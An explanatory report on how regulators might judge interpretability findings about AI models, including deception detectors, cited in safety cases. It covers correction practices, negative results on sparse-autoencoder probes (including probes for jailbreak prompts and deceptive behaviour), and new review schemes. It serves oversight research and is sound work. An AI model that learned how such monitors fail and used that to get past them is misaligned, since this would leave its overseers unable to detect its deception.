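Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of findings are flawed, that an expert who examines a flawed finding notices the flaw 60% of the time, and that experts never fault sound work. Of 1,000 findings, 300 are flawed. If experts examine one finding in ten, chosen at random, they look at 30 of the flawed ones and criticise 18. That leaves 982 findings without criticism, of which 282 are flawed. A finding that has drawn no criticism therefore has about a 29% chance of being flawed, only about one percentage point lower than before.

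If experts examine nine findings in ten, they look at 270 of the flawed ones and criticise 162. Of the 838 findings that escape criticism, 138 are flawed, or about 16%. In general:

chance of a flaw after silence = 0.3 × (1 − 0.6 × share examined) ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × share examined)

Experts are much more likely to examine a prominent paper from a leading company than a short note about one component, so a lack of criticism is better evidence for the paper's findings than for the note's. The regulator's detector might be described only in such a note.

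Knowing that a particular expert examined a finding and found no flaw would lower the chance that it is flawed from 30% to about 15%. Signed commentaries are therefore valuable even when they are favourable, because they show that somebody looked. But this estimate assumes that the expert would catch a flaw 60% of the time, which may be generous for someone who only reads the text. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors, and at that rate the chance would fall only to 23%.

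## Corrections and negative results published by the authors

Researchers are often the first to learn that their own finding was wrong, because they keep using the method after everyone else has stopped. If the finding concerns a closed model, they may be the only people who can discover the error. Many interpretability researchers announce such errors, sometimes at length, but this helps a regulator who relied on the original finding only if the regulator sees the announcement.

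### What a journal does about a mistake

A journal article has a fixed final text, the version of record, which the authors cannot quietly change. If someone finds an error that does not change the main conclusion, the journal publishes a correction. If the findings are unreliable, the editor can retract the paper. The editor can take either step even if the authors object. In both cases the journal publishes a dated notice that gives the reason, links it to the paper and leaves the original available. Databases collect these notices, so someone who looks up the paper should see them.

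Journal corrections and retractions are slow, and researchers often go on citing retracted papers. Editors issue notices when something in a paper was wrong or dishonest, but not usually when a later experiment changes what the result means. Hase and colleagues showed that successful edits were poor evidence about where a model stores facts, but the measurements in the ROME paper were still correct, so a journal would have had no reason to attach a notice. ROME also appeared at a conference, and conference chairs usually serve for a year. After that, it may be nobody's job to correct a paper they accepted.

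Authors can replace a paper on arXiv at any time. The site keeps every numbered version and shows the newest by default, but authors don't have to list what they changed. If they withdraw a paper, arXiv adds a notice with their reason and leaves the earlier versions up. Forum users and companies can edit their own pages.

| | Journal | arXiv | Forum or company page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides to correct | The authors or the editor | The authors | The author or the company |
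| What happens to the old text | It stays, with a linked notice | It stays, as a numbered version | The author can keep it or overwrite it |
| What a new reader sees | The paper and the notice | The newest version | Whatever the author chose to add |
| What someone who read it earlier receives | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and released a public set, Gemma Scope, for Google's open Gemma models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in a forum post that they had looked for a practical task where a good SAE ought to help, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against.

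The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts were decoys that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and decoys that were not in the training set. A developer would need a detector to pass this kind of test because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

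The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which could use all the activity at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes could use only one or a few components. The team expected this restriction to help with the new jailbreaks, because a probe with fewer components is less able to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE component could fit even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 components could fit them and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

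Part of the reason is that an SAE loses information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, an SAE component that seemed to respond to question marks separated the two classes very well. The team then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team cleaned up such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

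Smith and colleagues thought SAEs could still help people explore a puzzling behaviour but were unlikely to transform the field. They also thought researchers had probably invested too much in them. Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's auditing game, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that a probe limited to a few components might not beat one that can use everything, even if the SAE were perfect. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that his team had based the decision on several failed applications and known faults of SAEs as well as this experiment, and that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

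Marks's objection is a good reason not to judge from one task whether SAEs find real concepts. It matters less to a regulator assessing a detector, who mainly needs to know whether a simpler method works better. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is even closer to the regulator's case.

The team said it would turn to comparing versions of a model, studying models built to be deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. DeepMind researchers still contributed to the August 2025 account of attribution graphs, which depend on transcoders, although the March post had described transcoders, like SAEs, as unlikely to be a breakthrough. Nanda's 2026 review of the workspace paper was also cautious about the practical value of the J-lens.

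### A forum post with two conclusions

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels reversed their own positive result about SAEs at around the same time. They had reported it in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", after a two-week project supervised by Nanda. They compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on more than 60 classification tasks. The SAE probes did better in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were very few training examples. When they deliberately mislabelled many of the training examples, SAE probes did better on more than 60% of the tasks.

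They then expanded the work to 113 datasets and made the comparison stricter. For each dataset, they trained the ordinary methods, picked the best one using validation data, and then measured it on test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test score showed what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

A new method that is no better than the existing one will still win about half of the comparisons by luck. Someone who counts wins after seeing the test scores may treat those wins as a real advantage, but a practitioner who has to choose a method beforehand gains nothing. When the choice was made before seeing the test scores, sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes gave no advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data from a different source.

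Stronger baselines removed other successes. Letting the SAE probes use every word of a text instead of only the last raised their win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probe could do the same. The SAE had also found sentences that seemed to be mislabelled in a well-known grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe revealed the same problem, though less conveniently.

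In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels admitted that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and wrote that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a better baseline. ICML accepted their full study with colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which corrects a claim that never passed peer review.

They also added a note at the top of the original post with the old title and the new conclusion, that SAE probes are not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They left the text below it unchanged, including the original conclusion that SAE probes are a useful addition. Journals handle corrections similarly, keeping the old claim available with a notice attached. But someone who saved the post before the note was added, or who finds only its last paragraph quoted elsewhere, will get the wrong conclusion.

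The two negative results are not fully independent. DeepMind's post cited the study by Kantamneni and colleagues as parallel external work that supported its decision, but Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both. The two studies used different datasets, so their agreement is still some evidence, though weaker than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

### Changes to Anthropic's training advice

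Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which it asks readers to treat like comments made at a lab meeting, include several smaller corrections to its advice on training SAEs. The best documented correction concerns "dead" components, which are never active and so waste computing power. In January 2024 Anthropic recommended a method called ghost grads, which at each training step trains the dead components to predict whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, in the hope that they will become useful. Anthropic said this worked significantly better than its earlier method, resampling, which restarts dead components.

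A month later Anthropic reported a bug in its code, which had treated every component as dead at the start of training and so had applied ghost grads to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training results worse. Anyone who had carefully followed the January description had therefore been using a slightly different, and probably less effective, method. Anthropic added that ghost grads had helped a great deal in one-layer models but made little difference in larger ones.

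In March Anthropic wrote that, after other bug fixes and changes, several of the techniques it had recommended no longer gave meaningful improvements. By April, about three months after the recommendation, Anthropic had stopped using both ghost grads and resampling because fewer than 1% of its components were dead at the end of training. It has since added banners to the January and February notes saying that its views on ghost grads have changed.

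The February update also offered an explanation for the strangely similar components that Nanda had found in his 2023 replication. According to Anthropic, these components put almost all their weight on neurons that are weakly active throughout the data, and training shut them down before they came to represent anything useful. If so, the direction they share, which had seemed to be a finding about the language model, was mostly a by-product of how the team trained its SAEs. Anthropic described the explanation as potential and confirmed some of its implications on larger models.

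Negative results can also need correcting. In February 2024 Anthropic reported trying a different training penalty, based on the tanh function, to keep most components inactive. It improved the standard measures, but too many components were active too often and were hard to interpret. The team could not fix this and put the idea aside. In August Anthropic reported that the problem had gone away. Its best guess was that the April changes were responsible, but it had not run the experiments to check. By January 2025 a tanh penalty was part of the setup Anthropic offered outsiders as a starting point. The ghost grads notes have correction banners, but the February tanh note does not, so someone who reads only that page won't learn that the problem later went away.

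The January 2025 page also corrects its formula for an SAE's random starting values. It had given their limit as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions in the model's activations at the layer the SAE is trained on. For n = 4,096, the wrong formula makes the starting values 64 times too small. The undated notice gives both formulas.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, since few teams would report a bug that had improved their results. But the corrections are to training recipes, and none withdraws a claim about what a component in a Claude model represents. A safety case would depend on such claims.

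### Citing the earlier version

Heap and colleagues have changed the title of their January 2025 preprint on random networks, and they recommend treating automatic interpretability scores as useful but insufficient. The original title made a stronger claim about SAEs, and some citations may still use it.

In February 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* still listed the paper under its old title, with its arXiv number but no version number. Readers who look up that number will find the newest version and may wonder whether it is the right paper, because the title is different. Anyone who reads only the reference sees just the stronger claim in the old title. One reference list is too little evidence to tell how common this is, and researchers who cite an old title may well know about the revision. But a reference manager that saved the details in early 2025 will usually keep producing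 the old title until someone updates it.

### How much voluntary correction is worth

These corrections are credible partly because publishing them went against the researchers' own interests. DeepMind's team had spent years on SAEs before saying in public that the field had probably overinvested in them. Kantamneni and Engels gave up an encouraging result that had attracted attention. No editor was demanding that either team do so. Informal channels also made publishing easy. Smith and colleagues described their post as a collection of results that they did not think suitable for a paper, and a team that had to write a full paper might have left most of those results unpublished.

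However, readers see only the corrections that people chose to publish, and some corrections do more damage to the company publishing them than others. A company loses very little by admitting that ghost grads don't help on large models, but it could lose customers or prompt the regulator to step in if it admits that the deception detector in a released product misses a third of deceptive answers. Anthropic's record with training advice is therefore some evidence that its researchers are honest, but weak evidence that the company would correct a commercially important claim just as quickly. A journal editor could at least act without the company's consent, if someone outside the company had been able to find the error.

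Even a prompt and honest correction may not reach the people who need it. Outsiders quickly adopted ghost grads, and one contributor added the method to a public code library for training SAEs. Anthropic's banner appears on its own page, and someone who downloaded the library has no particular reason to look there. Neither does a regulator who filed a copy of the original post with a developer's safety case.

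### What to search before citing a finding

A developer who wants to cite an interpretability finding in a safety case should first reopen the original page rather than rely on a saved copy. On a forum, the correction may be in a note at the top or in the comments. On arXiv, the developer should compare the version it read with the newest one, including the title and abstract, and search for both titles if the title has changed.

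Readers often can't learn about a later correction from the original page alone. A reader of the February 2024 update would have to go through the later issues as far as August to learn what became of the tanh penalty. Kantamneni and Engels explained their change of mind in a separate post, so it helps to search by the researchers' names as well as by the title. Some teams make this easier by grouping their posts, as DeepMind does in *GDM Interp Progress Updates* on LessWrong.

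The developer should then check later papers that cite the finding, because a result such as ROME's may need reinterpreting even though its authors have nothing to retract. If the detector depends on public code, its bug reports are also worth reading. The safety case should give the version cited and the date of the last search, so the regulator knows which months still need checking.

None of this will turn up unpublished negative results. An outside researcher can ask the authors whether they still believe the claim and whether later experiments went against it. For the deception detector, the authors work for the developer, so the regulator should put both questions to the developer and ask for written answers.

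## New schemes for reviewing interpretability findings

Researchers have proposed two new ways to review interpretability findings. One is a journal that pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of what they thought of each accepted paper. The other is a shared website where anyone could attach a replication, criticism or correction to a finding at any time. Either would give a regulator more information than acceptance alone, but neither yet helps much with a finding about one company's closed model.

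### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal covers research on making AI systems do what people intend. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced it in 2026 and manage it, while a board of eight senior editors decides what to publish. Authors must first post their paper under their own names on arXiv or a similar site. Editors reject unsuitable papers and list the rest publicly so that any researcher can volunteer to review one. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper in private with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. Readers can compare the published paper with the version its authors first posted.

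The editors have suggested this payment formula as a starting point:

pay = ($100 + $20 × pages) × (2 if the review is excellent) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the public summary

Appendices don't count as pages, and the deadline is four weeks. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. For this paper, an excellent review would earn $500 more than a standard one, while each week saved would add only $100, so reviewers would have more reason to be thorough than to hurry. The editors think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable.

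The summary was originally called a reviewer abstract. One reviewer writes it, drawing on the whole discussion, and it appears beside the authors' abstract. The instructions suggest 150 to 500 words on the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. Reviewers should describe a fault specifically instead of calling something weak, so that readers can judge it. If the authors have not shared their code or data, the summary should warn readers. Authors don't have to endorse the text, but if they can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper before publication. This gives them some leverage, because an editor who has paid for the reviews may prefer milder wording to losing the paper.

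The organisers tried an early version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in Berkeley. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. Each paper cost about $850, which covered two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, which the organisers had worried about. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow.

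In one of the ODYSSEY papers, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson studied when random neural networks have nearly independent outputs, a question related to the limits of interpretability. Their abstract states the result, and the anonymous reviewer added that it was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. A reader outside the field would have had trouble working that out alone.

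The trial is weak evidence that payment works. It had no unpaid group for comparison, the conference also imposed deadlines, and when the organisers described the trial they had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants. The organisers took more than eight months to publish the nine papers in their first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD. But they had assigned those papers to reviewers at random, often outside the reviewers' expertise, so the promptness at ODYSSEY could have several causes.

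A trial at a medical journal provides better evidence, although it did not assign reviewers at random. The journal alternated between periods with and without cash offers in its invitations. Reviewers completed 50% of the requested reviews when the journal offered cash and 42% when it didn't, and took a median of 11 days instead of 12. Editors rated both sets of reports about equally good. Cash therefore seems to make reviews slightly easier to get, but this trial gives no reason to expect better ones. The Alignment Journal's extra pay for excellent reviews might improve quality, though ODYSSEY couldn't show whether it does.

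On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions, as the editors had planned. Authors had previously needed an invitation. The journal already listed papers under review on its website, including one on how to approve the actions of AI agents that may be misaligned. It does not seem to have published an accepted paper yet.

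### What the journal will not review

The Alignment Journal wants papers whose main claim would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Its editors will decline some kinds of paper without review, including interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

Most findings a developer would cite in a safety case are of this kind. Claims such as "this component represents deception in our current model" and "our probe caught 92% of this model's lies" stop mattering once the company retires the model. The company whose "deception" label Dr Mora relied on in the loan case could not get that label reviewed here, even if its experiments were careful.

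The company could try to submit a more general result. Its researchers might prove, for example, that any probe trained in a certain way misses at most 5% of deceptive answers, provided that those answers produce internal activity close enough, by a stated measure, to that of the training examples. The theorem would remain true after the model was retired, and the journal might well review it with the company's detector as an illustration. But the regulator would still need to know whether the deployed model meets the condition, which the reviewers might not have checked. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit similarly considered the DNA method and its application separately.

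The journal welcomes "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", which might include a study of how a deployed model deceives people. But it declines tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, so few studies of deployed models would probably qualify.

Criticism fits the journal's scope better, because the editors want more counterexamples to claimed guarantees and more refutations of published results. The DeepMind proof about the truth probe would be a natural submission, but the probe's original accuracy figures would not be enough on their own. When the journal was announced, its organisers said they did not yet plan to accept replications of empirical work.

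The editors are especially interested in ideas that could apply to future systems built differently from today's. One of the organisers had earlier given a more practical reason when a reader asked about the scope of the conference proceedings. They generally wanted to avoid topics that good journals already accepted, such as "almost all interpretability". This is reasonable for academic work, which can go to ICML or TMLR, but less convincing for company findings, which often don't. The new journal also gives companies no additional reason to seek review.

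### Money, conflicts and reviewers

*What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2021) makes the usual financial objection to paying reviewers, which is that publishers would need new systems to handle hundreds of thousands of small payments. This would be hardest on small publishers, and publishers would raise their prices to cover both the payments and the systems. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Alignment Journal, because it has few papers and plans to charge neither authors nor readers. Its editors compare their $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

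That comparison may be too favourable, because the journal presumably also has to pay for reviews of the papers it rejects. If it accepted a quarter of the papers it sent to reviewers, the reviews would cost $12,000 per published paper. The journal also depends on donors, who have funded its first year.

Payment creates conflicts of interest too. The editors concede that they might pay friends too generously, that reviewers may suspect favourable reviews earn more, and that outsiders may see the arrangement as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. They therefore treat payment as an experiment, which they will change or abandon if it has bad effects. A member of the advisory board can also act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

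A regulator would probably worry more about the journal's links with AI companies. One senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one adviser works on AI safety at OpenAI. When a reader asked about funding from AI labs, Riedel thought the money wouldn't be worth the risk of bias. The journal would at least have to add a disclosure to every paper by the company's employees and adopt rules to keep the editor and reviewers unbiased. Personal donations from current or former employees seemed more acceptable to him. But the same safeguards are needed when a DeepMind paper might reach an editor from DeepMind, even if the company has given no money. The editors had listed their conflict-of-interest policy as still to be settled.

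Some well-qualified reviewers can't accept payment. They include most government employees, such as UK AI Security Institute staff, and foreign graduate students on US education visas. The journal plans to let reviewers donate their fee to charity, which the editors admit is a much weaker incentive.

Reviewers may be hard to find, because alignment research is a small, young field without the thousands of experienced reviewers that a large medical publisher can call on. The Alignment Journal plans to have language models suggest people in neighbouring fields whom an editor might not know. Bad suggestions do little harm, since the editor can ignore them. Volunteers should also help. Some may want to support a friend or obstruct a rival, but the editors think this is no worse than letting authors suggest reviewers, as many journals do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate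 Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, claim that AI systems already write better reviews than well-paid experts. If this holds up, it would weaken the case for paying human reviewers.

Riedel hopes to eventually reduce the time from submission to publication to about a month. That would be fast for a journal, but a developer could easily release a model before the review was finished.

### Continuous review

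Lan and colleagues, who used the contradictory papers on group arithmetic to argue for auditing, want to supplement peer review with review that continues after publication. They propose a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results too small for their own paper. Researchers would turn the lessons into guidelines, and software would record which claims depend on which evidence.

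They illustrate an audit with an imaginary hospital model that reads a short description of a patient and labels it "urgent" if there are signs of a heart attack. Researchers alter the symptoms so that the model stops choosing "urgent", then restore the original activity in one component at a time. Restoring some components seems to bring back the "urgent" label, and the researchers conclude that these components do the reasoning. If medical guidance changed, the developer could adjust them without retraining the whole model. Auditors check the study before the hospital relies on it.

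| What the auditors do | What they find | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Define the behaviour | Symptoms such as chest pressure with arm pain should count as urgent | The paper |
| Collect the exact model version, code, settings and test data | They can rule out accidental differences | The developer's files |
| Read the altered descriptions | The grammar is intact and the medical meaning has changed | The descriptions |
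| Run the altered descriptions | The model gives fewer correct "urgent" labels, as it should | Use of the model |
| Trace the effect to particular layers, heads and words | The effects are where the paper reports them | The model's internal activity |
| Compare original, altered and patched runs | Patching seems to restore performance | The model's internal activity |
| Repeat the main plots on new prompts | The effects are about the same size | The model's internal activity |
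| Check how the study measured success | Several components have little or no useful effect on the decision | The model's internal activity |

The study passes every check except the last. The researchers had measured only how much each component raised the probability of "urgent", and that probability depends on everything else the model might have written. Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a score of 1 each and some irrelevant word a score of 2. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives "urgent" 21%. If patching a component lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 42%, although the model still has no preference between the two labels. The auditors therefore recalculate the results with a different measure:

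gap = score for "urgent" − score for "non-urgent"

For several components that had looked important, the effect on the gap is negligible or negative. Lan and colleagues conclude that the study's central claim fails, and that the hospital can't use it until the researchers repeat the work with a better measure. The auditors had already reproduced the main plots by then, but this hadn't helped them find the fault.

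On the proposed platform, the auditors could attach their recalculated gaps and code to the original study. Now such a result might end up in a private message or on a Discord server, where few people would find it.

Somebody could then propose a guideline that patching studies should report the gap between the scores of competing answers, and others would argue about it on the same page, citing experiments. They might well object that the gap ignores any third word that scores higher than both answers, the problem that the ICLR reviewer noticed in the "John and Mary" study. An open argument is a good way to find out that a sensible guideline would probably ask for both the gap and a measure that detects such a word.

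The record of dependencies would link the plan to adjust certain components to the claim that those components make the decision. It would link that claim to a particular plot, and the plot to the use of probability as the measure. Once the auditors showed that the measure was unsuitable, the software would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert everyone following them. A regulator who had filed the study a year earlier would get the alert, whereas only people who go back to the page see Anthropic's banner about ghost grads.

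Lan and colleagues suggest that software could also score how well the evidence supports each claim, but they want people to treat the scores as suggestions. No record would be complete, because every reason rests on further reasons, so people would stop at assumptions they were willing to accept. Researchers who disagreed could keep their own versions of the record. Having several versions suits a scientific debate, but a developer could cite the one most favorable to its detector.

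### What a checklist can miss

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be only one consideration among many. Their own demonstration illustrates the risk. They gave a language model a short account of a circuit for the "John and Mary" task and had it check the account against ten guidelines. The account passed eight, including one requiring evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task. It failed the other two, which covered whether the researchers had tried other random starting points and other ways of breaking ties.

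The language model checked only whether the text contained the right kinds of evidence. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's score on this task depends heavily on how researchers test it, which a regulator would not learn from a tick beside "sufficiency evidence."

The platform was still a proposal and had no users when Lan and colleagues published their paper. They hoped to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. Researchers already do some of the work proposed for the platform elsewhere, such as in LessWrong comments and Second Look Research's replications.

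Getting people to take part may be the hardest problem. The review series on the Alignment Forum never became a regular service, and Lan and colleagues accept that checking other people's work brings little prestige. They propose giving reviewers public portfolios and crediting small contributions, as GitHub does for programmers. This may attract students and newcomers who need to show what they can do, but it seems less likely to attract busy experts, and the scheme does not pay reviewers.

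An open site would also attract spam and people with a stake in the result. Lan and colleagues would let readers filter the discussion, for example to see only posts by verified experts. Verification would keep out trolls but not everyone with a stake, because in a field this small, many of the people who understand a finding best are its authors' colleagues or competitors.

Some critics think interpretability is too young for standards, or that its methods change too fast for standards to be useful. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, and that early drafts will show where people disagree. They answer the complaint that standards would restrict researchers by saying that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision. Because a guideline may be revised, a developer who cites one should give its date.

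Continuous review could be much faster than journal review, since anyone could post a criticism on the day a finding appeared. But there would be far too many claims to trace by hand, so the proposal relies on AI agents to follow the evidence and rerun code while people check their output. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing of the largest models may require too much computing power.

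### Reviewers inside the company

Half of the checks in the hospital audit require access to the model's internal activity. If the hospital had bought a closed model, an outsider with a paid account could at most run the altered descriptions, and only if the developer shared them. A careful reader might notice that the study reported only probabilities, but only someone with access to the model could find out which components failed on the better measure.

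Neither scheme solves this problem. The Alignment Journal's reviewers should count it against a paper if the work would be hard to reproduce, and the summary can warn readers about missing materials, but the finding remains unchecked. The platform that Lan and colleagues propose could display a replication only if someone was able to run one.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could in principle carry out the whole audit, but admitting them does not guarantee that they will check interpretability claims. Evaluators brought in to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, for example, may never look at a deception probe.

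Before giving weight to such a review, the regulator should ask who chose the claims, since a company could steer evaluators towards the results most likely to hold up. It should also ask whether the evaluators can read and alter the internal activity of the released model, and whether they can write their own code instead of only rerunning the company's scripts. To test the deception detector, the regulator could give the evaluators conversations that the company has never seen, some containing known lies, and ask how many of the lies the detector catches.

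Embedded evaluators also have conflicts of interest. They depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay, and may hope to be invited back. They would be more credible if the regulator paid them and the company could not block an unfavourable report. The company could reasonably insist on checking a report for security secrets, as long as it could not remove the result.

In a less intrusive scheme, outside reviewers would design a test and write down what they expect, and the company's staff would run it. Anthropic did something similar informally when it ran experiments that Dehaene and Naccache had suggested. The scheme needs no new security arrangements and could be done in weeks, but the reviewers would have to trust the company to run the test as written and report every result.
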